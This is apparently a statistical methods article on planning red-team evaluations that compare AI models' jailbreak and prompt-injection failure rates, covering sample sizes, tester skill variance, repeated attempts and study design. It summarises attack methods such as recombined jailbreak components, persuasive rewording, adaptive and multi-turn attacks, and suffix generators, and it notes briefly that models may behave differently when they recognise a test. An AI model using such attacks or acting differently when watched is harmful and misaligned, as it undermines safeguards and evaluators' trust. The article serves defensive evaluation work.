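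*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) describes a plan to estimate how much variance each part of its test contributes, including the attacks, starting prompts, judges and human annotators. The plan does not include human attackers, so it will not show how much of the variance comes from their skill either.

The data from Ganguli and colleagues are the most promising source. They include an anonymous identifier for each worker, the model attacked, the worker's rating of their own attack and an automated harmlessness score. An analyst could count ratings of 3 or 4 as successes, as the researchers did when they measured agreement, and fit a logistic mixed model with terms for each worker and each worker-model pair. Because some workers rated their own attacks generously, the analyst should repeat the analysis using a cut-off on the automated score to define success.

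Even then, the answer would come from crowdworkers who attacked 2022 models and reported success on about 35% of attempts. An evaluator planning a study of models that fail 1% of the time would have to convert the log-odds variance to the lower rate, as with a pilot on easier goals, and assume that the new testers differ from one another about as much as those crowdworkers did.

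## Why stronger attackers can need fewer trials

Hiring better testers can change both how often testers succeed on average and how much they differ from one another. Larger differences between testers make the comparison less precise when a separate group attacks each model. A higher average success rate often reduces the number of trials needed, because it makes model failures more common.

Suppose experts succeed on 40% of attempts against model A, novices succeed on 2%, and model B halves both rates. The table gives the number of trials needed to detect the gap with 80% power when separate groups attack the two models. Testers in the mixed group make 50 attempts each.

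| Testers | Failure rates on A and B | Skill share on A | Trials per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All novices | 2% and 1% | 0 | about 2,300 |
| All experts | 40% and 20% | 0 | 79 |
| Half novices, half experts | 21% and 10.5% | 0.22 | 1,800 |

The mixed group succeeds ten times as often as the novices but needs almost as many trials. If everyone in it had the same chance of success, 185 trials would be enough, so it needs most of its trials because its members' chances differ. The experts need only 79 trials, but their result does not apply to novices.

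### Evidence from a clean trial

Kaur measures how much an unsuccessful attack says about a model's safety. Suppose that an attack procedure succeeds with probability q₁ against an unsafe model and q₀ against a safe one. The evidence for safety from each clean trial, in bits, is

κ = |log₂[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]|

If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, a clean trial has a 10% chance of occurring with an unsafe model and a 90% chance with a safe one. It therefore multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine, which is 3.17 bits of evidence (one bit doubles the odds). With prompts that succeed 0.1% of the time against an unsafe model and 0.05% against a safe one, it would take about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence. Kaur, whose power audit found existing test suites too small for rare failures, concludes that better attacks are a more efficient remedy than more prompts. But a trial here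 is a whole campaign, and an expert's campaign may cost more than 4,400 automated prompts.

A high success rate against unsafe models does not by itself make a clean trial strong evidence of safety. If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.85, a clean trial is only 1.5 times as likely with a safe model, which is 0.58 bits of evidence. Five clean trials would provide 2.92 bits, less than one clean trial with the first procedure. If the two rates are equal, a clean trial provides no evidence.

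Even these figures overstate how informative the second procedure is, because they describe only clean trials. A safe model would survive five of the second procedure's campaigns in a row only about once in 13,000 times. Averaged over successes and failures, one trial against a safe model provides 2.5 bits of information with the first procedure and 0.018 with the second. Direct comparisons of two models have the same problem. Distinguishing failure rates of 90% and 85% takes 683 campaigns per model, while a handful is enough for 90% and 10%.

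### Random and expert-guided attacks

A July 2026 test by the research nonprofit FAR.AI shows how much attack quality can matter. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) broke known jailbreaks into 67 components and recombined them. They generated 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer designed another 500. They tried every combination on every model, starting with a few goals and adding more if the combination did well. A combination counted as broadly effective if it worked on at least 75% of the goals in one or more of five areas, such as biological or cyber threats.

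Of the 1,000 random combinations, 63 were broadly effective on Grok 4.5 and 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 500 expert-guided ones, 385 were effective on Grok and 231 on Gemini. If those proportions were the true rates, detecting the difference between the two models with 80% power would take about 300 random combinations per model, or about 36 expert-guided ones. Because both models faced the same combinations, a paired analysis might need as few as 167 random combinations or 18 expert-guided ones. The exact reduction depends on how many combinations worked on both models, which Timm and colleagues do not report.

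Expert guidance multiplied the odds of success by about 50 on Grok and 47 on Gemini. The odds on Grok therefore stayed at nearly the same multiple of those on Gemini, 3.7 for random combinations and 3.9 for expert-guided ones. But the gap in success rates grew from 4.5 to 31 percentage points, because the rates moved from near zero towards 50%. Timm and colleagues also found that each model was weakest in much the same areas under both methods, with a rank correlation of 0.93 in attack success rates.

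The figure of 36 applies only if the combinations are independent, which is doubtful because one person designed them all and reused favourite components. The red-teamer built them around 23 core strategies, with about 22 combinations for each. If results within a strategy had a correlation of 0.3, the design effect would be 7.2, and the 500 combinations would be equivalent to about 69 independent ones. That is still more than 36, so the difference between Grok and Gemini is convincing for attacks that this person would design.

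The results are weak evidence about experts in general, because the sample contains only one. Another red-teamer might prefer components that work better on Gemini. The random combinations make a reversal less likely, since they favoured the same model without relying on anyone's choice of components. Timm and colleagues adjust for similar attacks when they estimate the cost of breaking each model, reasoning that ten versions of one idea reveal less than ten different ideas. The counts of 385 and 231 do not include this adjustment.

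### Attackers who break everything or nothing

Neither method found a broadly effective attack on two other models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. With no successes in 500 expert-guided combinations, the upper bound on each model's attack success rate is no lower than 0.6%, and the test cannot rank the two models. This is a floor effect, in which attacks succeed too rarely to reveal a difference. The opposite is a ceiling effect, in which nearly all attacks succeed.

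FAR.AI warns in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that finding nothing does not certify a model as secure. The test left out more expensive attacks that adapt to a model's responses. Under its 75% threshold, a combination that worked on half the goals in every area would also count the same as one that never worked.

Suppose stronger attackers multiply the odds of success by the same factor on both models, as the expert roughly did on Grok and Gemini. The next table starts from rates of 10% and 5% and varies the attackers' strength.

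| Failure rate of A | Failure rate of B | Trials per model |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | about 4,190 |
| 10% | 5% | 432 |
| 59% | 41% | 112 |
| 95% | 90% | 432 |
| 99.5% | 99% | about 4,190 |

The comparison needs the fewest trials when attackers are strong enough to put the two failure rates on either side of 50%. Attackers stronger than that make the models harder to tell apart.

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, show that changing the attacker can raise the attack success rate from zero. In their benchmark, one language model tries to manipulate another into breaking the rules of a task. On three tasks, an attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the replies succeeded in 13 of 36 battles. Without that history it succeeded in none, although it had the same limit of 15 attempts per battle.

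When testers break every model, success rates show no difference between models, so evaluators can measure effort instead. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that its testers found vulnerabilities in every system they examined, but that breaking one model took 40 times as much expert effort as breaking another released six months earlier. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, describes an increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours. If each campaign had a constant chance of success per hour and continued until it succeeded, detecting a doubling of the average time to success would take about 33 campaigns per model.

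iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results from Gray Swan's new safety tracker. Within 15 attacks, hidden commands compromised two Gemini 4 models 2.3% and 2.5% of the time, and an Nvidia model 94.3% of the time. A few trials would distinguish the Nvidia model from either Gemini model, but distinguishing the two Gemini models from each other would take about 92,000 trials on each. An evaluator who needs to choose between the Gemini models should therefore look for stronger attacks.

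### Choosing attackers of the right strength

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, studied how an attack's success depends on the abilities of both the attacker and the target. They tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models, after removing the attackers' safety training so that the attackers would not refuse to take part. For each pair, they recorded the share of 50 harmful requests on which the attacker succeeded within 25 attempts, using its best method. They defined the capability gap as the log-odds of the attacker's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, minus the log-odds of the target's score.

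Their median curve across targets is

log-odds of success = 1.73 × capability gap − 0.79

An attacker as capable as its target succeeds on about 31% of requests. If the attacker scores 73% on the benchmark and the target 50%, the success rate is about 72%, and if the scores are reversed it is about 7%. With stronger attack methods, the success rate changed more sharply with the capability gap between attacker and target. This separates similar targets better in the middle of the range, but the rate also approaches 0% or 100% at smaller gaps. Panfilov and colleagues forecast that human red-teamers will become less effective as models surpass them, which would push success rates in comparisons based on human attacks towards 0%.

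A model's capability doesn't reliably predict how well it resists attack. Four early Llama models resisted far better than the curve predicts, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to their safety training. Davies reports only a weak relationship between capability and resistance (R² = 0.097) and credits engineering investment for improvements. Evaluators should therefore check attackers' strength in a short pilot instead of relying on benchmark scores.

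The attack with the highest success rate may not be the one that best separates the models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports the results of attacking Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with the same 7,826 harmful requests, using several methods. The last column below is calculated from those results.

| Attack method | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Trials per model for 80% power |
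|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises and templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | about 9,000 |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | about 390 |
| Adaptive search | 8.52% | 5.02% | about 800 |

Persuasion succeeds less often than adaptive search but needs half as many trials, because Opus is seven times as vulnerable to it as Fable. FAR.AI found no combination that was broadly effective on either model. Part of Fable's advantage under adaptive search came from attempts it didn't answer. When Franco counted only attempts that drew a response, the two models' rates were nearly equal, at 10.1% and 9.7%.

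Jain and colleagues found a similar pattern when three models attacked one another. Opus 4.6, the most successful attacker overall, broke the Opus defender in 15 of 105 battles and the Gemini defender in 22 of 105. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a weaker attacker, broke them in 7 and 24. At those rates, separating the two defenders would take about 510 battles per defender with Opus attacking and 72 with Gemini attacking. The samples are small enough that chance could explain this difference between the attackers.

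Changing the attack can also change the ranking, as it did in Anthropic's prompt-injection tests. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes tests of 15 closed models with single messages and with conversations in which the attacker could adapt. On single messages, Claude models had failure rates in the low single digits, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a relatively high rate. In the longer conversations, the Claude models failed 11% to 16% of the time and Nova 2 Lite about 8%, the lowest rate of any model tested. Evaluators should therefore first identify the attackers that matter to the decision, then consider which of those can distinguish the models in fewer trials.

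### Testing the attackers on a vulnerable model

If neither model fails, the evaluator needs to know whether the attackers could have found a failure. A positive control, which is a reference model known to have the weakness or dangerous ability in question, can help answer this. The attackers' success rate against it is an estimate of q₁. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the success rate.

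A few control trials give only a rough estimate of q₁. If attackers break the reference model in nine of ten campaigns, the exact 95% interval for q₁ runs from 0.55 to 0.997. With q₀ at 0.1, a clean campaign against the model under test multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine if q₁ is 0.9, but only by two if q₁ is 0.55. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a model that evaluators already know to be acceptably safe. Kaur suggests using an upper bound for q₀, which gives a cautious estimate of the strength of the evidence.

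The reference model also has to resemble the model under test. Grok and Gemini served as informal controls in FAR.AI's test, since their failures showed that many of the combinations worked on at least one model. But the same combinations could still have missed a weakness in Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, whose safeguards may block different attacks. Kaur adds that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. If the model under test does this and the reference model does not, a clean result will mean less than the reference model's failure rate suggests.

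Evaluators can also use a reference model to check whether attackers have changed between rounds of testing. Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after Fable 5, using a newer attacking model. The persuasion success rate rose from 0.42% to 7.63%, but some of that increase may have come from the attacker. Franco notes that attacking Fable 5 again with the newer model would settle the question, but had not run that test.

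## Comparing models when attackers may try many times

An attacker who fails once can usually try again, so the chance that at least one attempt works may matter more than the chance that the first one does. Differences between testers make a single-attempt failure rate harder to estimate without changing its value, but they do change the chance of at least one success in many attempts. Two models can therefore fail equally often on single attempts and differ greatly in how well they resist persistent attackers.

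### The chance of at least one success

Suppose tester *i* succeeds with probability *pᵢ* on each attempt at a goal, and one attempt does not affect the next. The tester then fails *N* times in a row with probability (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ. Averaging over testers and subtracting from 1 gives

success within N attempts = 1 − E[(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ]

If all testers have the same chance *p*, this reduces to 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If their chances differ, using the average in the simpler formula gives too high a value for two or more attempts. The table shows three populations that each succeed on 1% of single attempts.

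| Population of testers | Skill share, ρ | Within 10 attempts | Within 100 | Within 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All succeed 1% of the time | 0 | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| Success rates follow a beta distribution | 0.1 | 6.8% | 21% | 35% |
| One in a hundred always succeeds, the rest never | 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Retrying helps testers most when their attempts fail by chance. In the beta population, about two testers in three have less than a 0.1% chance of succeeding on each attempt, so most of them still have no success after 100 attempts. In the last population, retrying does not help at all.

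These figures are for one person making all the attempts. If 100 different people make one attempt each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% in all three populations, because every attempt comes from a newly chosen tester. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the equivalent result for attempts that each target a randomly chosen harmful request. A developer worried about many casual attackers can therefore compare single-attempt rates, but one worried about persistent individuals has to compare success within N attempts.

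### How two models can swap places

Suppose model A has a flaw that only some testers know how to exploit, while model B occasionally fails against any tester. A fails on 2% of attempts, and testers' success rates against it follow a beta distribution with a skill share of 0.1. B fails on 1% of attempts, whoever the tester is. A is twice as vulnerable to a single attempt, but the two models are almost level at 24 attempts, and B is more vulnerable from the 25th onwards. Within 100 attempts, a tester has a 37% chance of breaking A and a 63% chance of breaking B.

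Both rankings are correct, and more trials would only confirm them. Near the crossover, the models are so similar that no practical number of trials could tell them apart. An evaluator therefore has to choose *N* based on the threat, for instance how many attempts an attacker can make before the developer closes the account.

Feng and colleagues observed such a reversal between two methods of attacking GPT-4.1-mini. One randomly changes letters and capitalisation in a request, and the other, ADV-LLM, is a language model trained to write suffixes that get round refusals. ADV-LLM did better on single attempts, but the random changes had overtaken it by 15 attempts. Within 1,000 attempts, the random changes succeeded on 93% of requests and ADV-LLM on 75%. The study compared two attacks on one model, but the same arithmetic applies to one attack on two models.

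### Differences between prompts

In that experiment, each success probability was for a harmful request rather than a person. This is true of most published work on repeated attempts, because an automated attacker can try every request hundreds of times. The formula stays the same, with *pᵢ* as the chance of success on request *i*. Success within N attempts is then the share of requests on which the attacker succeeds at least once, and it does not measure how much human testers differ.

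The temperature experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues shows the effect of changing only how much the chance of success varies between requests. Single responses succeeded about equally often at all but the highest temperatures. However, the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature, because fewer requests had a chance close to zero.

Repeated attempts can also make a jailbreak seem more effective than it is. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests, without any jailbreak, to a Llama 2 chat model 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests worked at least once. In an earlier study of the same requests, 31% had worked on a single attempt, and the best of 17 jailbreaks had reached 88% within about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point difference does not reliably measure what the jailbreak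 added. But much of the jailbreak's apparent advantage over the plain requests came from having about 50 attempts instead of one.

More attempts can also erase the differences between models. After the 2025 agent competition, the organisers selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models in the competition's 44 scenarios. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that with one attack per scenario, models failed in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attacks per scenario, most models failed in close to 100% of scenarios, and with 100 attacks, nearly all failed in nearly every scenario.

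Distinguishing a model that fails in 20% of scenarios from one that fails in 60% takes about 20 scenarios per model, so 44 are enough. At 100 attacks, however, the models' failure rates hardly differ. The result is strong evidence that a persistent attacker with a library of proven attacks could break any of these models, but it is little help in choosing between them.

### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

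Running 1,000 attempts at every request is expensive, so evaluators want to predict the result from fewer. The obvious method, putting each request's observed success rate into the formula, underestimates the risk. A request that works 0.5% of the time has a 61% chance of never working in 100 attempts. Its predicted chance of working at least once in 1,000 attempts is then zero, when the true chance is 99%.

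Feng and colleagues' method, SABER, instead fits a beta distribution to the number of successes on each request, as the beta-binomial model does for testers. The distribution's first parameter, α, determines how quickly the unbroken requests run out. If S₁₀₀ is the observed success within 100 attempts, the prediction for *N* attempts is

1 − (1 − S₁₀₀)(100/N)^α

For example, if half the requests are still unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, about a quarter should remain after 1,000.

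The researchers tested SABER on 159 harmful requests, using all 12 combinations of three attack methods, two target models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted the success rate within 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.0 points for the obvious method. It used 15,900 attempts per combination, a tenth of the number needed to measure the rate directly.

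An average error of 1.7 points is small enough to rank models that are far apart. The 12 combinations contain six comparisons between the two targets, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, and SABER ranked them correctly in five. In the sixth, GPT-4.1-mini was slightly more vulnerable, at 88.6% against 88.0% for Llama, but SABER predicted 82.5% for GPT-4.1-mini and 88.9% for Llama, a gap of about six points in the wrong direction.

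The method also counts the judge's false alarms as successful attacks, and these accumulate over many attempts. SABER accurately predicts how often the judge would flag harm, which may differ from how often the model causes it.

A beta distribution also implies that every request will eventually work. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which some fraction of requests can never work, so the curve levels off below 100%. But 100 attempts can hardly distinguish a request that never works from one that works once in 10,000 attempts, and the difference matters when predicting results for far more attempts than were made.

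Finally, SABER assumes that attempts are parallel and independent. An attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than SABER predicts. For example, when the language-model attacker could see its earlier attempts, it broke targets that it otherwise never broke.

### What each outcome costs to measure

An evaluator can compare two models by their single-attempt failure rates, by whether testers succeed within a set limit, by the number of attempts or hours before the first success, or by the share of testers who ever succeed. The next table gives the number of testers per model needed for 80% power when all testers are equally skilled, each pursues one goal, and the failure rate is 1% for model A and 0.5% for model B.

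| Limit on attempts per tester | Single-attempt rate | Success within the limit | Attempts to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 468 | 478 | 453 |
| 100 | 47 | 65 | 64 |
| 500 | 10 | 114 | 35 |

Testers use all their attempts when measuring the single-attempt rate, but they can stop at the first success for the other two outcomes. With a limit of 100 attempts per tester, the 65 testers who stop at their first success make about 4,600 attempts per model on average, almost the same as the 4,700 that 47 testers make without stopping.

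Raising the limit from 100 to 500 attempts makes success within the limit a worse measure, because testers then break A 99% of the time and B 92% of the time. The number of attempts still distinguishes the models, since testers need twice as many on average to break B. The last column uses the log-rank test, the standard way to compare times to an event. Whatever the limit, this test needs about 65 successes in total to detect a halving of the success rate per attempt.

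Differences in skill change these sample sizes. Suppose testers come from the beta population with a skill share of 0.1, a separate group attacks each model, and each tester's chance of success per attempt is half as high against B. With 100 attempts per tester, comparing single-attempt rates takes about 430 testers per model. Comparing the share of testers who succeed within 100 attempts takes about 1,100, because that share falls only from 21% to 16%. The drop is small because most testers would fail against either model and the strongest would usually succeed against both.

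The share of testers who ever succeed falls only if some of them can no longer break the model at all. If B blocks half of all attacks at random, everyone who can break A can still break B eventually, so the share stays the same and testing more people would not reveal the improvement. If B instead removes a flaw that half the successful testers relied on, the share halves. Detecting a fall from 10% to 5% would take 432 testers per model, however many attempts each made.

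Evaluators who can automate the attack don't have to choose *N* in advance. If they record *c* successes in *n* attempts at a request, the chance that *N* of those attempts, picked at random, include at least one success is

1 − C(n − c, N) / C(n, N)

where C(n, N) is the number of ways to choose *N* attempts from *n*. One success in 100 attempts gives a 10% estimate for success within ten. Feng and colleagues note that this estimator, which comes from research on code generation, works only when *N* is no larger than *n*. One set of records can therefore show whether two models swap places anywhere up to that number.

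### When testers give up

A tester who stops after 100 failed attempts might have succeeded on the 101st or never. Statisticians call this observation censored because the evaluator knows only that the first success would have taken more than 100 attempts.

Leaving out the testers who failed is a serious mistake. Suppose equally able testers have a 1% chance of success per attempt against A and a 0.5% chance against B. The first success then takes an average of 100 attempts against A and 200 against B. If testers must stop after 100 attempts, those who succeed take an average of 42 attempts against A and 46 against B. The twofold difference almost disappears because these averages exclude every search that would have taken more than 100 attempts.

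If the chance of success per attempt is constant, dividing the number of successes by the total number of attempts, including those by testers who failed, recovers the rates of 1% and 0.5%. If the chance varies, the Kaplan–Meier method calculates the fraction of testers still trying who succeed at each attempt number, then combines these fractions into a curve showing the probability of success within *N* attempts.

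The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that testers who stop early would have done as well as those who continue, but red-team testers often stop because they are making no progress. Suppose half the testers have a 2% chance of success per attempt, and the other half have no chance and quit after ten attempts. The method estimates that 85% of testers would succeed within 100 attempts, but only 43% would if everyone continued. This bias distorts a comparison most when one model discourages testers more than the other, for instance by refusing more bluntly. Requiring all testers to continue until they succeed or reach a fixed number of attempts avoids the bias.

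The choice between counting attempts and counting hours also matters. One tester may spend an hour on a single careful attack while another sends fifty quick variations. If the hours include waiting time, a model that answers slowly will appear more secure.

### Rates at several attempt counts in system cards

Some system cards (the documents developers publish with new models) now report attack success rates for more than one number of attempts, mostly for prompt injection. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives three rates for Opus 4.5 from a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks. VentureBeat reports rates for Opus 4.6 when it operates a computer through the graphical interface. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the July 2026 card for Opus 5, which includes competitors' models. The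 last column shows what the single-attempt rate would imply if every attempt had the same chance of success.

| Model | One attempt | Several attempts | If every attempt had the same chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | nearly 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |

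All the observed rates are lower than those in the last column, so some scenarios or attacks must give attackers a much better chance than others. At a constant 17.8% per attempt, the success rate against Opus 4.6 would have passed 78.6%, the rate observed at 200 attempts, by the eighth attempt. Extrapolation can also fail. For Opus 4.5, a beta distribution fitted to the rates at one and ten attempts predicts about 85% within 100 attempts, but the observed rate was 63%.

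Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are one pair whose observed ranking stays the same at every number of attempts up to 15. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 only 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, so its failure rate with fewer attempts on the same test cannot be higher than that. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 3.1% of single attempts, and its rate cannot fall when attackers get more attempts.

Opus 5's failure rate within 15 attempts is 2.0% and Sol's is 20.0%, so confirming that Opus 5 is better would take only about 44 independent campaigns per model. Smaller gaps in the same card need far more campaigns. Confirming that Opus 5 improves on Opus 4.8, whose rate The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives as 5.5%, would take about 460 per model, and separating Opus 5 from Mythos 5, at 2.6%, would take about 9,800. Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 in September as its most robust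 model yet on this benchmark, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced its successor in November. Gaps between such models are likely to be at least as hard to confirm.

The number of scenarios often limits these comparisons more than the number of attempts. For Opus 4.6, the attack success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, so the test probably had 14 scenarios. Even if the safeguards protected three scenarios and exposed none, a split that uneven in either direction would occur a quarter of the time if safeguards had no effect.

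An Anthropic page on browser defences has the same weakness. It reports that attacks succeeded 1.4% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 2.4% against Haiku 4.5, both with improved safeguards. Each rate is based on about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, and the difference is statistically significant if the attempts are independent. But the attacker had 100 attempts in each environment, so each result may cover only 22 to 32 environments. If the two models faced separate sets of environments, a correlation of just 0.01 between attempts in the same environment would make the difference nonsignificant. Using the same environments for both models would help, just as it helps to have the same testers attack both models.

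Opus 5's browser test was larger. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios, which gives a 95% upper bound of 2.3% on the share of similar scenarios in which those attackers would succeed. Another model would have to fail in at least six of the same scenarios for the difference to be statistically significant.

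## Planning a comparative red-team evaluation

Suppose a developer is about to replace chat model A with model B and wants to know whether B's failure rate is half of A's. Earlier tests suggest that A fails on about 10% of attempts by professional testers.

### Turning the question into a testable claim

The developer can plan a study to detect a halving of the failure rate. If B's true rate is 5%, exactly half of A's 10%, the study will probably find that B fails less often than A, but no sample size is likely to show that B's rate is at most half of A's. If B's true rate were 3%, showing that it is below half of A's would take about 1,010 independent trials per model, while showing that it is below A's would take only 191. The developer therefore plans to test only whether B fails less often than A, and to report a confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates.

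The developer also has to define the population of attackers that the claim covers. It chooses freelance security testers who have attacked chatbots professionally, work alone and have no access to the models' internals. It recruits at random from a list of such people, because volunteers may differ from the rest. The smallest gap that matters is five percentage points, since a smaller improvement would not justify switching.

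The testers will pursue 60 goals from the developer's usage policy, and the claim will cover only those goals.

### What the pilot can settle

The developer is still training B, so it runs the pilot on A and an early version of B. Twenty testers make 50 attempts on each. Suppose the results match those in the earlier example of estimating the skill share, ρ. The estimate of ρ on A is then 0.05, with a 95% range of 0.02 to 0.13. The variance of the tester-by-model interaction is about 0.0023, with a plausible range of 0.0002 to 0.0078.

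A planner who uses the middle of such a range risks having too little power if the true variance is larger. Candel and van Breukelen (2026), in *Efficient design of partially nested randomized trials*, recommend a maximin design, which has the best possible power in the worst plausible case. The planner sets a range for each unknown variance, then finds the cheapest design that reaches the intended power at the largest values. If the true variances are smaller, the power will be higher than planned.

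Candel and van Breukelen acknowledge that the worst case may be unlikely and that planning for it may make the study expensive. They describe other designs that stay close to the best one across the whole range, but these don't guarantee adequate power. The developer plans for the worst case because an inconclusive study would delay the release.

### More testers or more trials per tester

Recruiting and training a tester costs money before the first attack, and each attack adds to the bill. Let *c* be the cost per tester and *s* the cost per trial. When a separate group attacks each model, *k* testers making *m* trials each cost k(c + ms), and the variance of the estimated failure rate is proportional to [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]/k. Multiplying the two removes *k* and gives the cost of a given precision:

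cρ + s(1 − ρ) + smρ + c(1 − ρ)/m

Only the last two terms depend on *m*. One rises with *m* and the other falls, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

m = √[(c/s)(1 − ρ)/ρ]

Candel and van Breukelen give the same formula for the number of patients per therapist. The table applies it to failure rates of 10% and 5% when a tester costs 100 times as much as a trial. The calculation uses the normal approximation, and the last column gives the cost as a multiple of one trial's cost.

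| Skill share, ρ | Best number of trials per tester | Testers per model | Cost per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 9 | 1,800 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 57 | 7,410 |
| 0.3 | 15 | 150 | 17,250 |

A planner does not need to know ρ precisely to choose *m*. If ρ is 0.1, running 15 or 60 trials per tester instead of 30 raises the cost of the same precision by only 9%. However, the number of testers needed depends heavily on ρ, so guessing too low leaves the study with too few testers. Hiring 432 testers per model for one attempt each would remove the need to estimate ρ but cost about 43,600.

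In a crossed design, the interaction takes the place of general skill. The formula then uses the share of variance in the difference between one attempt on A and one on B that comes from lasting differences in testers' gaps:

ρ(gap) = Var(δᵢ) / [Var(δᵢ) + L_A + L_B]

Var(δᵢ) is the interaction variance, and L_A and L_B are the luck components for the two models. Each extra attempt per model adds two trials, so the cost ratio becomes c/2s.

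### Setting the numbers

Watson, Girling and Hemming (2023) report in *Optimal study designs for cluster randomised trials* that when researchers can switch clusters between treatments in both directions, the most efficient design almost always gives each cluster both treatments. The developer can switch testers freely between models and expects what they learn along the way to cause little bias, so it chooses a crossed design, in which each tester tests both models.

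L_A and L_B add up to about 0.13 in the pilot. With the worst-case interaction of 0.0078, ρ(gap) is 0.057 and the best number of attempts is 29 per model, which the developer rounds to 30. The number of testers required is

7.85 × (0.0078 + 0.13/30) / 0.05² = 38

A correction for the small sample raises the number of testers to 40. If each tester costs $1,000 and each attempt $10, the study costs $64,000. A design with a separate group of testers for each model, planned for the worst-case ρ of 0.13 on both, would need 144 testers making 26 attempts each and would cost about $181,000.

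A plan based on the pilot's central estimate of the interaction would have required only 23 testers. But if the worst case were true, those 23 would have about a 54% chance of detecting the halving. With 40 testers, the chance is 80% in the worst case and about 97% if the central estimate is right.

These numbers would change if the developer extended the claim to other goals of the same kind. If the gap between the models varied across goals with a standard deviation of ten points, a list of 60 goals would contribute about half of the variance allowed in the study. The developer would then need about 80 testers instead of 38, before the small-sample correction. Writing 300 goals and giving testers different selections of 60 would reduce the number of testers needed to 43.

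A developer that has to use separate groups of testers can manage with slightly fewer testers by making the groups unequal in size. *Optimal design of cluster randomized trials allowing unequal allocation of clusters* (Copas and Hooper, 2021) shows that the number of clusters (here, testers) in each group should be proportional to the standard deviation between clusters in that group. If B halves every tester's success rate, it also halves that standard deviation, so two thirds of the testers should attack A. When each tester makes many attempts, this split needs about 10% fewer testers than equal groups. Copas and Hooper also advise keeping enough clusters in each group for the planned analysis, and use a minimum of ten in one example.

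Part of the scoring budget should also go to adding judges if the claim is meant to hold for judges outside the study. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) analyses about 373,000 scores from nine language-model judges. For a fixed number of scores, the best plan always divided them between more test items and more judges, and with more scores available, it used more judges. Adding a third judge stabilised the ranking of systems more than doubling the number of items did.

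### Simulating the study when formulas fail

According to Watson and colleagues, exact formulas usually cover only simple cases, such as linear models and clusters of equal size. Red-team data often don't fit these cases because a few testers may have most of the successes, some testers may drop out, and goals may differ greatly in difficulty.

The developer can instead simulate the study. The program gives each of 40 simulated testers a random general skill and a separate random advantage or disadvantage against B, and gives each goal a random difficulty. It then generates 2,400 successes and failures, removes the attempts the developer expects to exclude, and runs the planned test. After 1,000 repetitions, the share of significant results is an estimate of the power. If that share is 80%, its standard error is 1.3 percentage points.

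Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues planned their sample this way in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (October 2026). They asked people and the language model Llama 3.3 to rewrite statements so that a language model trained to detect lies would misjudge them. The attackers had up to ten attempts to turn an apparent lie into an apparent truth, or the reverse. The researchers wanted to know whether the difference between people and Llama depended on the direction of the change.

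One study fitted a multilevel model to a pilot of 386 attack sequences and simulated 1,000 datasets for each candidate sample size. When the simulations reused the pilot's statements and topics, power was 76% with 304 sequences, 93% with 456 and 97% with 608. The study also ran simulations with the effect set to zero to check that the test gave false findings only about 5% of the time.

Pilot studies often overestimate effects, so the researchers repeated the simulations with 75%, 50% and 25% of the pilot effect. At 50%, they needed 1,216 sequences to reach 80% power. At 25%, none of the sample sizes they tried was enough. They set a target of 650 sequences, which allowed for losing about 10% to exclusions, and collected 660.

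The study lost 24% of its sequences. Llama's rewrites were too short in 52 sequences, 37 people failed attention checks, and the researchers removed the 70 human rewrites that independent raters judged least faithful to the original story. The remaining 501 sequences gave over 90% power to detect an effect as large as the pilot's, but not enough power to detect one half that size. The observed effect was 13 times its standard error, so the losses did not affect the main conclusion.

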